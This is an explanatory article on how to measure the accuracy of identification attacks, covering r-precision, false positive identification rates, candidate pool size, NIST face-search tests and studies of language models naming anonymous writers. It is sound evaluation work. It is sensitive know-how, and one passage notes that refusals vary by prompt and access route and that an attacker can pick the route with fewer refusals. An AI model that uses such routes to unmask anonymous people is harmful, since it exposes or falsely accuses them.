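Wang proposed a measure for this purpose, called *r-precision*, in which r is the number of visits to unmonitored pages for each visit to a monitored one. In the terminology used here, it is

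**r-precision = TPR / (TPR + wrong-match rate + r·FPIR)**

This is the same formula as before with the top and bottom divided by π, which makes r equal to (1 − π)/π. A value of r = 10 therefore means a base rate of one in 11, or about 9%, and r = 1,000 means about 0.1%. (Readers who look up the paper should note that Wang uses the letter π for precision, not for the base rate.)

Including r in the formula separated the effect of the base rate from the effect of a larger web, which researchers had confused. They had enlarged their open-world tests by adding unmonitored pages, which also lowered the base rate, and when the results got worse, they concluded that the attacks could not cope with a large web. When Wang held r constant and trained two of the attacks on more unmonitored pages, precision generally rose because the programs had more examples of what to ignore.

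None of the six published attacks that Wang tested reached 4% precision at r = 1,000. Wang then made them abstain more often. One method compares an attack's score for its best guess with its scores for the next best guesses, and rejects the best guess if the scores are too close, much as Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix algorithm did. This rule raised the best attack's precision from 1.4% to at least 78%, with a recall of 32%.

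Wrong matches and false alarms also need separate counts because the formula multiplies only false alarms by r, even though both put a wrong name on somebody. Combining the counts makes a system look worse than it is when matches are rare, and leaving out the queries without a match makes it look better.

### What zero errors can prove

Wang's 78% is a lower bound on precision because the attack's FPIR may not be zero. The attack raised no false alarms on 50,000 unmonitored pages, but a system with a small positive FPIR could do the same. Assuming an FPIR of exactly zero would have given a precision of 99.6%.

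If a system makes no errors on n independent queries, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on that error rate. When the probability of an error on each query is p, the chance of making none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is 3% for 100 queries and 0.06% for 5,000.

Wang used the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, for fewer than ten false alarms. Unlike the rule of three, it also works when there are a few errors. Wang's example is an attack with 36% recall, no wrong matches and two false alarms in 50,000 pages, an FPIR of 0.004%. At r = 1,000, its precision is 0.9. But the Wilson upper bound on the FPIR is about 0.015%. Using this bound and accounting for the uncertainty in recall lowers the precision to 0.70, so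 Wang would report the result as "at least 0.70".

The upper bound corresponds to about seven false alarms in 50,000 pages instead of two, and those five extra false alarms lower the precision by nearly 20 percentage points. The size of the test matters even more when there have been no errors. Another of Wang's attacks also raised no false alarms, but it ran so slowly that Wang tried it on only 5,000 unmonitored pages. With a recall of about 20%, its guaranteed precision at r = 1,000 was 18%.

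### One match in ten thousand queries

In their open-world experiment on Reddit comments, Lermen and colleagues ran two simpler versions of their system on about 5,000 queries with a match and another 5,000 without one. They used the formula to calculate recall at 90% precision for many base rates. As matches became rarer, recall levelled off at around 9%. They report that the system could still find at least 9% of the matches, while getting 90% of its names right, when only one query in 10,000 had a match.

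That would require an extremely low FPIR. With a recall of 9%, a base rate of 0.01% and no wrong matches, the rearranged formula allows an FPIR of one in a million. If the claim were true, it would be alarming, because an attacker could search a huge population for a handful of people and trust almost every result.

A test with 5,000 unmatched queries cannot measure a rate that low. The smallest nonzero FPIR it can measure is one in 5,000, or 0.02%. At a base rate of 0.01%, this would limit precision to 33% even with perfect recall. The reported 90% precision is therefore possible only at a threshold where the system named nobody for any unmatched query, making the estimated FPIR zero. Recall levels off because, once the estimated FPIR is zero, the base rate cancels out of the formula and precision stays the same however rare matches become.

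By the rule of three, zero errors in 5,000 queries leave an upper bound of about 0.06% on the FPIR. At that bound, a recall of 9% and a base rate of 0.01% give a precision of 1.5%, not 90%. Lermen and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from the formula in their appendix. The appendix also shows the effect of the base rate as curves for several levels of precision, but the text does not state how many false identifications each point is based on.

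The next table gives the precision for three possible values of the true FPIR, assuming a recall of 9% and, generously, no wrong matches.

| True FPIR | Chance of no errors in 5,000 queries | Precision at a base rate of 10% | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.02% | 37% | 98% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.06% | 5% | 94% | 60% | 1.5% |

The experiment is good evidence that the system can be precise when one query in ten has a match. When one in 10,000 has a match, the same results are compatible with almost any precision from 1.5% upwards. In a population of a million accounts, 100 of which have a match, the system would correctly identify nine people. For 90% of its identifications to be correct, it could make only one false identification among the other 999,900 accounts. With a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.06%, it would make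 about 600 false identifications.

Using Wang's version of the Wilson bound instead would lower the 1.5% to 1.2%. To establish an FPIR of one in a million with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed about three million unmatched queries with no errors.

The way the system abstains is another reason for caution. The selection prompt has the model pick the best candidate from a shortlist, so the confidence threshold has to filter out queries without a match. In the simplest version, confidence is the similarity between the query's profile and the candidate's. Lermen and colleagues sorted all their queries by this score and found it barely better than random at ranking queries with a match above those without one.

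That version could find 9% of the matches without a false identification only if about 450 matched queries scored higher than every unmatched one. That could happen if the top of the ranking contained only matched queries and the rest was thoroughly mixed, but the result would then depend on a small group of unusually distinctive people.

The researchers warn that their estimates have high variance when matches are rare, and they present the wider claim as a conjecture. Their plots of recall against the base rate would be more informative if each curve stopped where the 5,000 queries are too few to estimate recall reliably.

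### An attack that survived real traffic

A threat can persist in open-world testing. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, tested website fingerprinting against real Tor users, whose browsing is much messier than that of an automated browser in a laboratory. They ran a guard relay, the first relay a user's traffic passes through, and recorded ordinary users' traffic patterns without storing their addresses or learning which pages they visited. They used their own computers to load the 103 monitored pages repeatedly from different countries.

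The researchers trained the programs on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada, so that a program could not succeed just by learning the quirks of one connection. Deep Fingerprinting, the 2018 method of Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, performed best, with 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall at a base rate of 9%. Two newer methods that had done slightly better on laboratory data found almost nothing.

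These results are for page loads that pass through a single guard. Tor has since introduced Conflux, which splits the traffic between two routes. When the guard saw only one route, Deep Fingerprinting's precision fell to 56% and its recall to 29%, with the same training and test locations and base rate. A guard with a much faster connection than other guards could recover much of the lost performance, because Tor would send more of the traffic through it.

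The 95.6% precision applies to a base rate of 9%, which the researchers chose because it separates good programs from bad ones. They also report a precision of 98.7% at a base rate of 50%. Together with the recall, these two figures imply an FPIR of about 0.34% and a wrong-match rate of about 0.9%. Putting these rates into the formula gives the precision for rarer pages.

| Base rate | Precision |
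|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% (reported) |
| 9% | 95.6% (reported) |
| 1% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

The last row is probably closest to the truth for the pages in the experiment. Shadbeh and colleagues chose obscure pages so that real users would hardly ever visit one and be mislabelled as unmonitored traffic. They estimate that at most one in 10,000 random visits is to any of these pages. If an attacker used the program on everybody passing through the relay, at the threshold that produced the 95.6% figure, about 97% of the visits it flagged would be flagged wrongly. The attacker would do much better with a user already suspected of visiting one of the pages regularly.

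A stricter threshold or more training data would also raise precision. With ten times as many examples of unmonitored traffic, Shadbeh and colleagues cut the FPIR from about 0.8% to 0.2% at a recall of 90%, which raised precision at a base rate of 1% from 53% to 80%. They could also lower the FPIR to about 0.05% and still recognise most of the pages reliably. If recall at that setting were 75%, precision would be about 60% at a base rate of 0.1%, but only about 13% at 0.01%.

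## How the number of candidates changes the error rate

The precision formula takes the FPIR as given, but a system's FPIR depends on the candidate pool. In a larger pool, the system compares each query with more strangers, and every extra stranger is another chance to name the wrong person.

Pool size is easy to confuse with the base rate because both usually get worse when a system is used outside the laboratory. Pool size determines how many strangers could fit a query by coincidence, while the base rate is how often the pool contains the person being sought. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose somebody wants to know who runs an anonymous account about a town's hospital. The hospital's 1,000 employees are an obvious pool, but the owner might be a patient. Searching all 100,000 residents makes it more likely that the owner is in the pool, but also adds 99,000 people who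 might fit by coincidence.

### The chance of a coincidental match

Let p be the random match probability, the chance that one stranger fits the query. The chance that this stranger does not fit is 1 − p. If the strangers are independent of one another, the chance that none of N strangers fits is (1 − p)^N. Otherwise at least one of them does:

**chance of at least one coincidental match = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

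With a p of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Strangers in the pool | Expected number who fit | Chance that at least one fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A one-in-a-million fit is strong evidence in a pool of 1,000 people but weak evidence in a pool of 10 million. About ten strangers in the larger pool will fit, so even if the true owner is also there, a random pick from the people who fit has only about a 10% chance of being the owner.

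If a system names somebody whenever at least one candidate fits, the formula also gives its FPIR. To keep the FPIR at 1% in a pool of 10 million, p would have to be about one in a billion. With less distinctive evidence, strangers are likely to match even in much smaller pools. In the example of the beekeeper who once lived in Oslo, the random match probability was 1 in 500, so a pool of 1,000 profiles has an 86% chance of containing at least one stranger who fits.

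This is why a good result in comparison can be useless for search. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about tests by the US standards institute NIST, cites Apple's figure of about one in a million for the chance that a stranger's face unlocks a phone. That rate is fine for a phone, which compares each face only with its owner's. At the same rate, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 strangers per search.

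### Look-alikes and the limits of the formula

The formula assumes that p is the same for every query and every stranger, and that each stranger fits independently of the others. None of these assumptions is quite true of real people.

Some queries fit far more strangers than others. Suppose 1% of anonymous accounts are so generic that one stranger in 10,000 fits each one, and no stranger fits the rest. The average p is one in a million, so for a pool of 10 million the formula predicts a coincidental match for practically every account. But only the generic 1% have any, and each of those has about 1,000. A tester who uses the average p will overestimate how many queries have coincidental matches, and badly underestimate how many strangers fit those queries.

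Strangers differ too, and here the error is usually in the opposite direction. The size of a pool means little without knowing who is in it, because some strangers are much more likely to be falsely matched than others. Grother reports how often one face comparison algorithm falsely matched different men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, and about one in a million or lower when one was born in each country. For a photo of a young Ghanaian man, a pool of 1,000 young men from Ghana would therefore produce as many false matches as a pool of at least 645,000 from Poland.

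Identical twins are the extreme case. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, according to the same talk, and adding that twin to the candidates can affect the error rate more than adding a million strangers.

Colleagues, co-authors and regulars in the same small forum can write alike. An employer looking for a leaker among 200 employees has a small pool and perhaps a high base rate, but the employees share jargon and many grievances. If one colleague in 50 fits the leaked text, about four innocent people will fit it. A tester who had estimated p from random pairs of internet users would have expected none.

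Filtering a pool leaves candidates who are harder to tell apart. Narrowing a million accounts to the 1,000 that belong to nurses in Leeds removes 999,000 people who were unlikely to match a Leeds nurse and keeps most of the likely matches. The search becomes easier, but it is still harder than a search of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, which most tests use. The same problem arises when police search large fingerprint databases.

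### How NIST measures face search

Face recognition has had large open-world tests for years. NIST calls the candidate pool a gallery and the true match a mate. It writes the FPIR as FPIR(N, T), a function of the gallery size and the threshold, which makes it hard to report the rate without the gallery size. NIST also reports a *miss rate*, the share of searches with a mate in the gallery that fail to return the mate. If the system returns only one candidate, recall is 1 minus the miss rate.

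Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people, one photo each. With no threshold, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches. Searching without a threshold suits an investigator who looks through a list of candidates, but it returns a list even when the person is not in the gallery.

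The results were much worse when the algorithms had to abstain. At a threshold where only one in 1,000 searches without a mate returned anybody, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5% of the people who were in the gallery, and the others in the comparison missed more than 8%. Their miss rates rose steeply once the FPIR fell below about 1 in 400, because some true matches had low scores due to old or poor photos, while some strangers had very high scores because they were twins or other look-alikes. A threshold high enough to exclude the look-alikes also excluded the true matches with old or poor photos.

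Even the 1-in-400 rate requires very accurate comparisons. The study included 331,201 searches for people who were not in the gallery, or nearly four trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25% means about 828 of those searches returned a false positive, or roughly one false match in five billion comparisons. A developer could truthfully advertise the one-in-five-billion figure, but a police force that ran 400 searches a day for people outside the gallery would still get about one wrong name a day.

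The technology has improved since 2021. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1% for NEC's algorithms. It also says they identified people correctly 99.85% of the time, which is true only of searches for people in the gallery. In his 2026 talk, Grother includes "There is a mate in the database" among the conditions under which a face search will always succeed. The size of the improvement is hard to judge from the 2021 and 2024 miss rates alone, because they are comparable only if they come from equally large galleries of similar photos.

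In the 2021 tests, enlarging the gallery from 640,000 to 12 million people raised every algorithm's miss rate considerably less than letting up to 18 years pass between the two photos. Anonymous accounts might likewise be harder to identify when the author has changed jobs, cities and opinions since writing the posts.

Some of the high-scoring pairs labeled as strangers in NIST's data were one person enrolled under two identities. Online accounts have the same problem. When Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, eight of the profiles belonged to people with several linked accounts, and the researchers found four more alternative accounts. They accepted any of a person's known accounts as correct, but a match to an account they had missed would have counted as wrong. Such labeling mistakes hardly matter when the error rate is 5%, but at one in a million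 they could outnumber the system's own mistakes.

### Recall from 10 to 89,000 candidates

Lermen and colleagues repeated their LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes, drawn at random from their roughly 89,000 Hacker News users. The table gives recall at 90% precision for two versions of the system. The simpler one picks the account whose profile is most similar to the query. In the full version, language models choose from the 100 most similar accounts and then check the choice.

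| Candidates | Full system | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

A larger pool lowers recall in two ways. Some strangers outscore the true owner, and the attacker must raise the threshold to keep precision at 90% despite the extra wrong names, which discards some correct matches. Still, the full system's recall fell only 13 percentage points between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates, while the simpler version's fell 21. The full system's careful checking of a few good candidates evidently makes it less sensitive to pool size.

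The last two rows come from a straight line that the researchers fitted to the six measurements:

**recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)**

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the share of people the full system finds by about 9 percentage points. If that trend continued, the system would still find 27% of people when searching among 100 million candidates, and nine out of ten names it gave would be correct.

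### How far to trust the line

The largest pool in the experiment had 89,000 candidates, so the last row extrapolates to a pool more than a thousand times larger. The line fits all six measurements to within about 3 points, but other reasonable curves also fit and give different estimates for 100 million candidates.

The pools of 10 and 100 are a doubtful basis for estimating recall in a pool of 100 million. All four of their recall figures are whole numbers, compared with only one of the eight for the larger pools, so the researchers may have used fewer queries for them. A straight line through the four larger pools alone gives 35% at 100 million. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through all six points, which can never fall below zero, gives 19%, though it fits somewhat less well. The choice of shape also matters for the simpler version, whose line drops below zero before 10 million candidates.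 The paper reports those values as 0%, but a real system would probably still find a few very distinctive people.

Its starting point is also uncertain at higher precision. For 99% precision and 89,000 candidates, the paper gives a recall of 33.0% in its discussion of pool size and 45.1% in its main results. This 12-point gap is nearly as large as the effect of going from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates at 90% precision.

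The line's accuracy also depends on who the extra candidates are. The experiment enlarged the pool with more Hacker News users, many of whom are programmers like the people sought. Hacker News does not have 100 million active users, so a real pool of that size would have to include people from elsewhere. Most of those people would look nothing like a programmer, so the line might be too pessimistic. The line is too optimistic for a smaller pool that the attacker has already filtered by city and profession, because that pool would contain far more look-alikes than a random one of the same size.

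Every query in the experiment had a match. A recall of 27% at 90% precision means the system named the wrong person for about 3% of queries. If it also named somebody for 3% of unmatched queries, and only one query in ten had a match, its precision would be about 47%. To get back to 90%, the attacker would have to raise the threshold and accept a lower recall. Nobody has measured the false positive identification rate (FPIR) with that many candidates, so it could be much higher or lower than 3%.

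A second extrapolation by the same team shows how much the rate at which recall falls depends on the data. They ran their strongest system on the divided Reddit histories with pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, always including the true match. With 10,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision was 67%, slightly better than the 63% in the LinkedIn test. But their fitted line puts recall at only about 35% with a million candidates, compared with 45% for LinkedIn. Recall falls by roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase in candidates, and would be almost zero at 100 million. Lermen and colleagues call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error, and they describe the claim that such attacks work at internet scale as a conjecture.

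The measurements do support the more modest conclusion that being one of up to about 100,000 candidates gives people only limited protection. Similarly, in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of location data to test the argument that people are safe in large datasets, and found that the risk fell only slowly as the dataset grew.

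### A scaling law for identification

A straight-line fit implies that each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers accuracy by the same amount, but it doesn't explain why. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, *Nature Communications*, 2025) starts from a statistical model of how identifiable people are. The method uses Bayesian statistics to estimate identifiability from a small test, then predicts how accurate the same technique will be in a larger population. It applies to many kinds of identification, including browser fingerprinting, which recognises internet users by details such as their time zone and browser settings.

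According to the University of Oxford's *Pioneering new mathematical model could help protect privacy and ensure safer use* (2025), the law's predictions are up to ten times better than those of earlier rules of thumb. The law is therefore a more promising way to extrapolate than a line through six points, and applying it to the LinkedIn results would help check the 27%.

A scaling law still does not replace a representative test. Rocher and colleagues found that many techniques perform impressively in small studies but worse in real populations, which are larger and more diverse. A law fitted to people who link their own accounts would forecast only how well a system identifies people in larger groups of the same kind.

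### When a list of names helps

Giving a model a long list of candidates can improve its accuracy, even if searches get harder as the number of candidates grows. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%, far more than the margin of error of about 2 points on each figure.

The list narrowed the pool to the people on it. Without the list, the model could answer with the name of any researcher it had learned about, or even invent one. The list may also have helped the model identify reviewers whose work it had learned but whose names it would not otherwise have produced.

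The overall figures understate the gain for people on the list, because they include reviewers who had opted out of being listed. The model correctly identified about 90% of the listed reviewers. If it had identified listed and unlisted reviewers equally well before it was given the list, its failure rate on the listed ones fell from about 45% to 10%.

A closed-book result like the 55.4% can therefore understate the danger to someone whose name is on a short public list, such as a conference committee, a company's staff or a club's members. The list also increases the danger to everyone else on it, because a model that must choose from the list will name an innocent person whenever the real author is missing.

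### What a shortlist result means

Some tests measure how often the true match is among a system's top few candidates. In the Reddit test with 10,000 candidates, similarity search ranked the right account first for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%. Picking 15 accounts at random would include the right one only 0.15% of the time.

Including the right person in a 15-name shortlist for 80% of queries with a match is far from identifying 80% of people. For 100 such queries, the system produces 1,500 suggestions, of which about 80 are right, a precision of about 5%. If only one query in ten has a match, precision falls to about 0.5%, because the system still lists 15 names when the right person is not in the pool.

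In Lermen and colleagues' system, a language model chooses one of the 15 shortlisted accounts, so the system's recall cannot exceed 80%, however well the model chooses. The system achieved 67% recall at 90% precision, which shows that the model usually chose correctly when the right account was on the shortlist.

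## Whom the test results describe

To score an identification test, the tester has to know who is behind each account. This excludes the people with the most to lose from being identified, those who have hidden so well that nobody knows who they are. Published error rates therefore describe people whose identities researchers could find out some other way.

### Where the correct answers come from

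The easiest way for researchers to get *ground truth*, the known correct answers, is to find people who have revealed their own identity and then hide it. Lermen and colleagues had a language model do this by following a set of rules. It deleted anything that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, such as a personal website or username, and replaced the names of projects the person had founded with general descriptions. It kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous might never have mentioned a local business or a colleague, and the researchers say these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

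Splitting one user's history in two avoids this problem because it doesn't require the user to have revealed anything. But the history has to be long enough to split. In their test on dated Reddit comments, Lermen and colleagues kept only users who had written at least 200 comments over at least three years, with at least 100 on each side of the one-year gap. This excludes throwaway accounts, which people often create for a single sensitive post. Both halves also come from the same username, so the writer had no reason to hide that one person wrote both. Someone with a secret second account might avoid mentioning their job or city on it.

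A third method is to try to identify people who really are anonymous and judge the matches by hand, as Li did with the interviews of scientists. Li compared the methods, timeline and team in each transcript with those of the proposed publication. However, Li repeated the search until it produced no new top-rated matches, and every repetition was another chance to find a convincing wrong paper. Li sent Anthropic a few of the matches for verification, but by Li's account the reply was about the participants' consent. An organisation that knows the true identities could check such a list privately and publish only the number of correct names.

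That is roughly how Desai and colleagues used the ICML reviews, which one of them could score because he had helped run the conference. ICML reviewers expect to be anonymous, so this is probably the best of the four methods. But it covers an unusual group, because machine learning researchers publish a lot under their own names, which gives a model plenty to learn from. The reviews also date from 2020, before reviewers could have a chatbot write them.

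Accuracy varies widely even among reviewers in one field. The same team collected 398 private reviews from six people, including some of the researchers. On ordinary reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers 66% of the time and the other four 23% of the time. The reviewers had made little effort to disguise their writing. When another model reworded all 398 reviews to hide the author's style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16%.

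### Do false positive rates carry over to real use?

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for real targets, but they argue that their false positive rate, the chance that the system names a wrong person instead of abstaining, still applies. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should make more wrong guesses about an average internet profile than about the profiles in their tests. They conclude that when their system names somebody, the name is likely to be correct in any setting.

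This conclusion would not follow even if the false positive rate were the same everywhere, because precision also depends on how many right names the system gives. In their own film test, for example, the system correctly matched 8.5% of the 9,781 users, or about 832 people, at 90% precision, so it also gave about 92 wrong names. Recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those with ten or more. The groups' recall figures average to the overall 8.5%, so the researchers seem to have used one threshold for everybody. The next table shows what precision would be in each group if the wrong names were spread evenly over all users, as the argument assumes.

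| Films in common | Users | Right names | Wrong names, if spread evenly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 147 | 44 | 77% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 310 | 35 | 90% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 259 | 11 | 96% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 116 | 2 | 98% |

Identifications of people who share less about themselves would have lower precision than identifications of the average user, even with the same error rate, and rarer matches would lower precision further.

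The assumption that the false positive rate stays the same is more plausible for some people than for others. A profile with little information should not fit any candidate well, so a well-designed system would abstain. The web-searching agent mostly abstained on the Reddit careers forum, where many users had written only about generic software topics. But its wrong-match rate was 20% for the Reddit academics, compared with 3% on the careers forum and 7% on Hacker News. The two Reddit groups are small, so chance may explain some of the difference.

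Look-alikes are another possible explanation. The researchers had left the academics' institutions and research interests in their profiles, and those details can fit several people in the same department, so a profile that looks like strong evidence may not distinguish the author from a colleague. False details are also a risk, because a whistleblower who pretends to work in a different office could lead the system to someone who does work there.

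The argument also depends heavily on the system being "well-calibrated", meaning that, for example, 90% of the names it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But a system calibrated on people who link their own accounts may be overconfident about people who hide. To recalibrate it, an attacker would need a set of hidden people whose identities are already known.

The one experiment that measured an FPIR used 5,000 users without a match, but they had passed the same activity filters as everybody else, so they too had years of comments. Nobody has measured how often the system names somebody for a throwaway account with five posts, or for a nurse whose own profile is missing from a pool of nurses.

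In a related task, models clearly gave more wrong names when the people to be named were obscure. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three older models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, was over 98% for rarely cited papers and under 37% for highly cited ones. The share of the models' answers that were invented followed almost the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt asked for author names and nothing else, which discouraged abstention, and because people who publish papers are not hiding.

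### What an average hides

Desai and colleagues measured how familiar a model was with each writer by showing it only the person's name or username and asking for a rating from 0 to 3. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs on 93% of comments by the most familiar users and 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar ones, so its average accuracy of 31% describes neither group.

A similar difference appears when the users are grouped by how much they had posted in the same forum over a year.

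| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

About half of the comments in the test came from people with more than 50 posts. If only a tenth did, and accuracy stayed the same both for those people and for everyone else, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy would fall from 31% to about 16%.

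Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. The researchers had asked Claude to suggest forums with long posts, and kept only comments with at least 200 words of the user's own text. They also left out sensitive disclosures, so the results provide little evidence about the comments that people most want to keep anonymous.

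Longer texts are generally easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Peer reviews were much easier to attribute when the reviewer cited their own work. In a set of 1,559 signed journal reviews, the model identified 80% of the 106 reviewers who did so, compared with 17% of the others.

Nearly half of those 1,559 reviews were probably written by AI, according to the detector Pangram. Fable 5.2 identified 21% of all the reviewers, but 39% when the researchers removed the reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI. The 39% figure is closer to the risk for somebody who writes their own reviews, and the 21% figure is closer to what an attacker would achieve on recent reviews without first filtering out the AI-written ones.

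The five runs on Reddit comments also show that a model's repeating an answer does little to prove it right. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments. That answer was right for 310 of them and wrong for the other 94 (23%), though a few of the wrong answers may have been "anonymous" or something similar. A rule like Wen and Li's, which keeps only names that recur across runs, removes unstable guesses, but some people's writing evidently leads the model to the same wrong person repeatedly.

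### How far to trust a confident answer

An attacker who doesn't know which writers are familiar to the model can look at its stated confidence instead. On Desai and colleagues' public texts, Fable 5.2's answers were right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. These answers included about four fifths of all its right answers and gave a wrong name for only about 3% of all the texts.

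These figures come from a sample that was about half journal reviews and 40% Reddit comments, a mixture no real attacker would have. If familiar writers were rarer, the 87% would fall by an amount that depends on how many of the wrong answers were about familiar writers' texts, which the paper doesn't report. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that all the confident right answers were about familiar writers' texts. The last column is also based on the assumption that familiar writers wrote half the texts in the original sample.

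| Familiar writers, compared with the sample | Mistakes only on familiar writers | Mistakes equally common on all texts | Mistakes only on unfamiliar writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Half as many | 87% | 76% | 68% |
| A fifth as many | 87% | 56% | 42% |
| A tenth as many | 87% | 39% | 25% |

The first column is the optimistic case for an attacker. It could be close to the truth if the model reliably reports low confidence on texts by unfamiliar writers. The researchers have familiarity ratings and confidence scores for many of these texts, so they could count the confident mistakes in each familiarity group to find out which column is most realistic.

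An attacker could also set a higher confidence threshold. Only 0.3% of all Fable 5.2's answers, or about nine texts in the sample, were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. But the same stated confidence can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. Among answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 53% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated at least that much confidence in 72% of its answers.

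### When a test makes a model look too safe

The biases in the choice of people mostly make identification look easier than it is. The way a tester runs the model can make it look harder. Desai and colleagues compared two prompts on 500 Reddit comments and 500 journal reviews, in samples with extra texts by familiar writers. In the long prompt, which they used for their main results, they asked the model for detailed observations and for a best answer even if it was unsure. In the short one, they asked only who wrote the text. They sent both prompts to Fable 5.2 through the API, the direct connection that programmers use, and through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

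| Prompt and route | Reddit: right | Reddit: wrong | Reviews: right | Reviews: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, API | 181 | 299 | 134 | 308 |
| Short, API | 157 | 139 | 128 | 166 |
| Long, Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 97 | 87 |
| Short, Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 47 | 17 |

A tester who used the short prompt in Claude Code would conclude that Fable 5.2 could identify about 4% of these Reddit users. The same model identified 36% through the API with the long prompt. Most of the difference comes from refusals, and the most common reason given for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person. An attacker can choose the route with fewer refusals.

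The prompt also affects false accusations. Through the API, switching from the long prompt to the short one lost 24 of the 181 right names on Reddit but removed 160 of the 299 wrong ones. The long prompt is therefore better for measuring how many people a model can expose, but it exaggerates how many people an attacker would falsely accuse if they allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

Giving the model more time to reason can uncover weaker memories. Among users it rated as only a little familiar, Fable 5.2 identified 18% of comments at high effort, the setting used in the main tests, and 38% at maximum effort. This group contained 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. For very familiar users, accuracy was already around 90% and hardly changed. Open questions can also miss knowledge that a model has. When Zhong and colleagues turned their authorship questions into multiple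 choice, they found that the models' failures on obscure papers came mainly from trouble recalling the names, not from never having learned them.

Newer models can quickly make a test result out of date, especially for less prominent people. Opus 5.5 identified the author of one of 39 stories by writers with fewer than 100 ratings on the book site Goodreads. The newer Fable 5.2 did so for seven.

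## What a likelihood ratio says and does not say

An error rate describes how a system performs on a whole group, but someone given a single name wants to know how likely it is to be right. Courts face the same problem when a voice, a fibre or a threatening letter seems to point to a suspect. Many forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. People easily mistake it for the probability that the match is right.

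### Bayes' rule in odds form

A likelihood ratio compares how well two competing hypotheses predict the evidence. For an anonymous account and a named profile, the first hypothesis (H₁) could be that one person owns both, and the second (H₂) that the account belongs to somebody else. If E stands for the evidence, such as the details they share, the ratio is

**likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)**

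where P(E | H₁) is the probability of finding that evidence if H₁ is true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence on the odds that H₁ is true:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

A ratio above 1 favours the match, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The top of a likelihood ratio measures how similar the two traces are, and the bottom measures how common that similarity is among other people. *A response to “NIST experts urge caution…”* (Morrison, 2017) gives the example of a blond offender and a blond suspect. They are just as similar in Beijing as in Stockholm, but the match is much stronger evidence in Beijing, where few other people are blond.

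If the true owner would be certain to match, the numerator is 1 and the ratio is 1 divided by the random match probability. The ratio of 500 for the beekeeper from Oslo rests on this assumption. If the owner's profile would mention both the bees and Oslo only one time in five, the ratio falls to 100. One person's writing varies from text to text, so a comparison of texts always needs both the numerator and the denominator.

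### Two ways to misread a match

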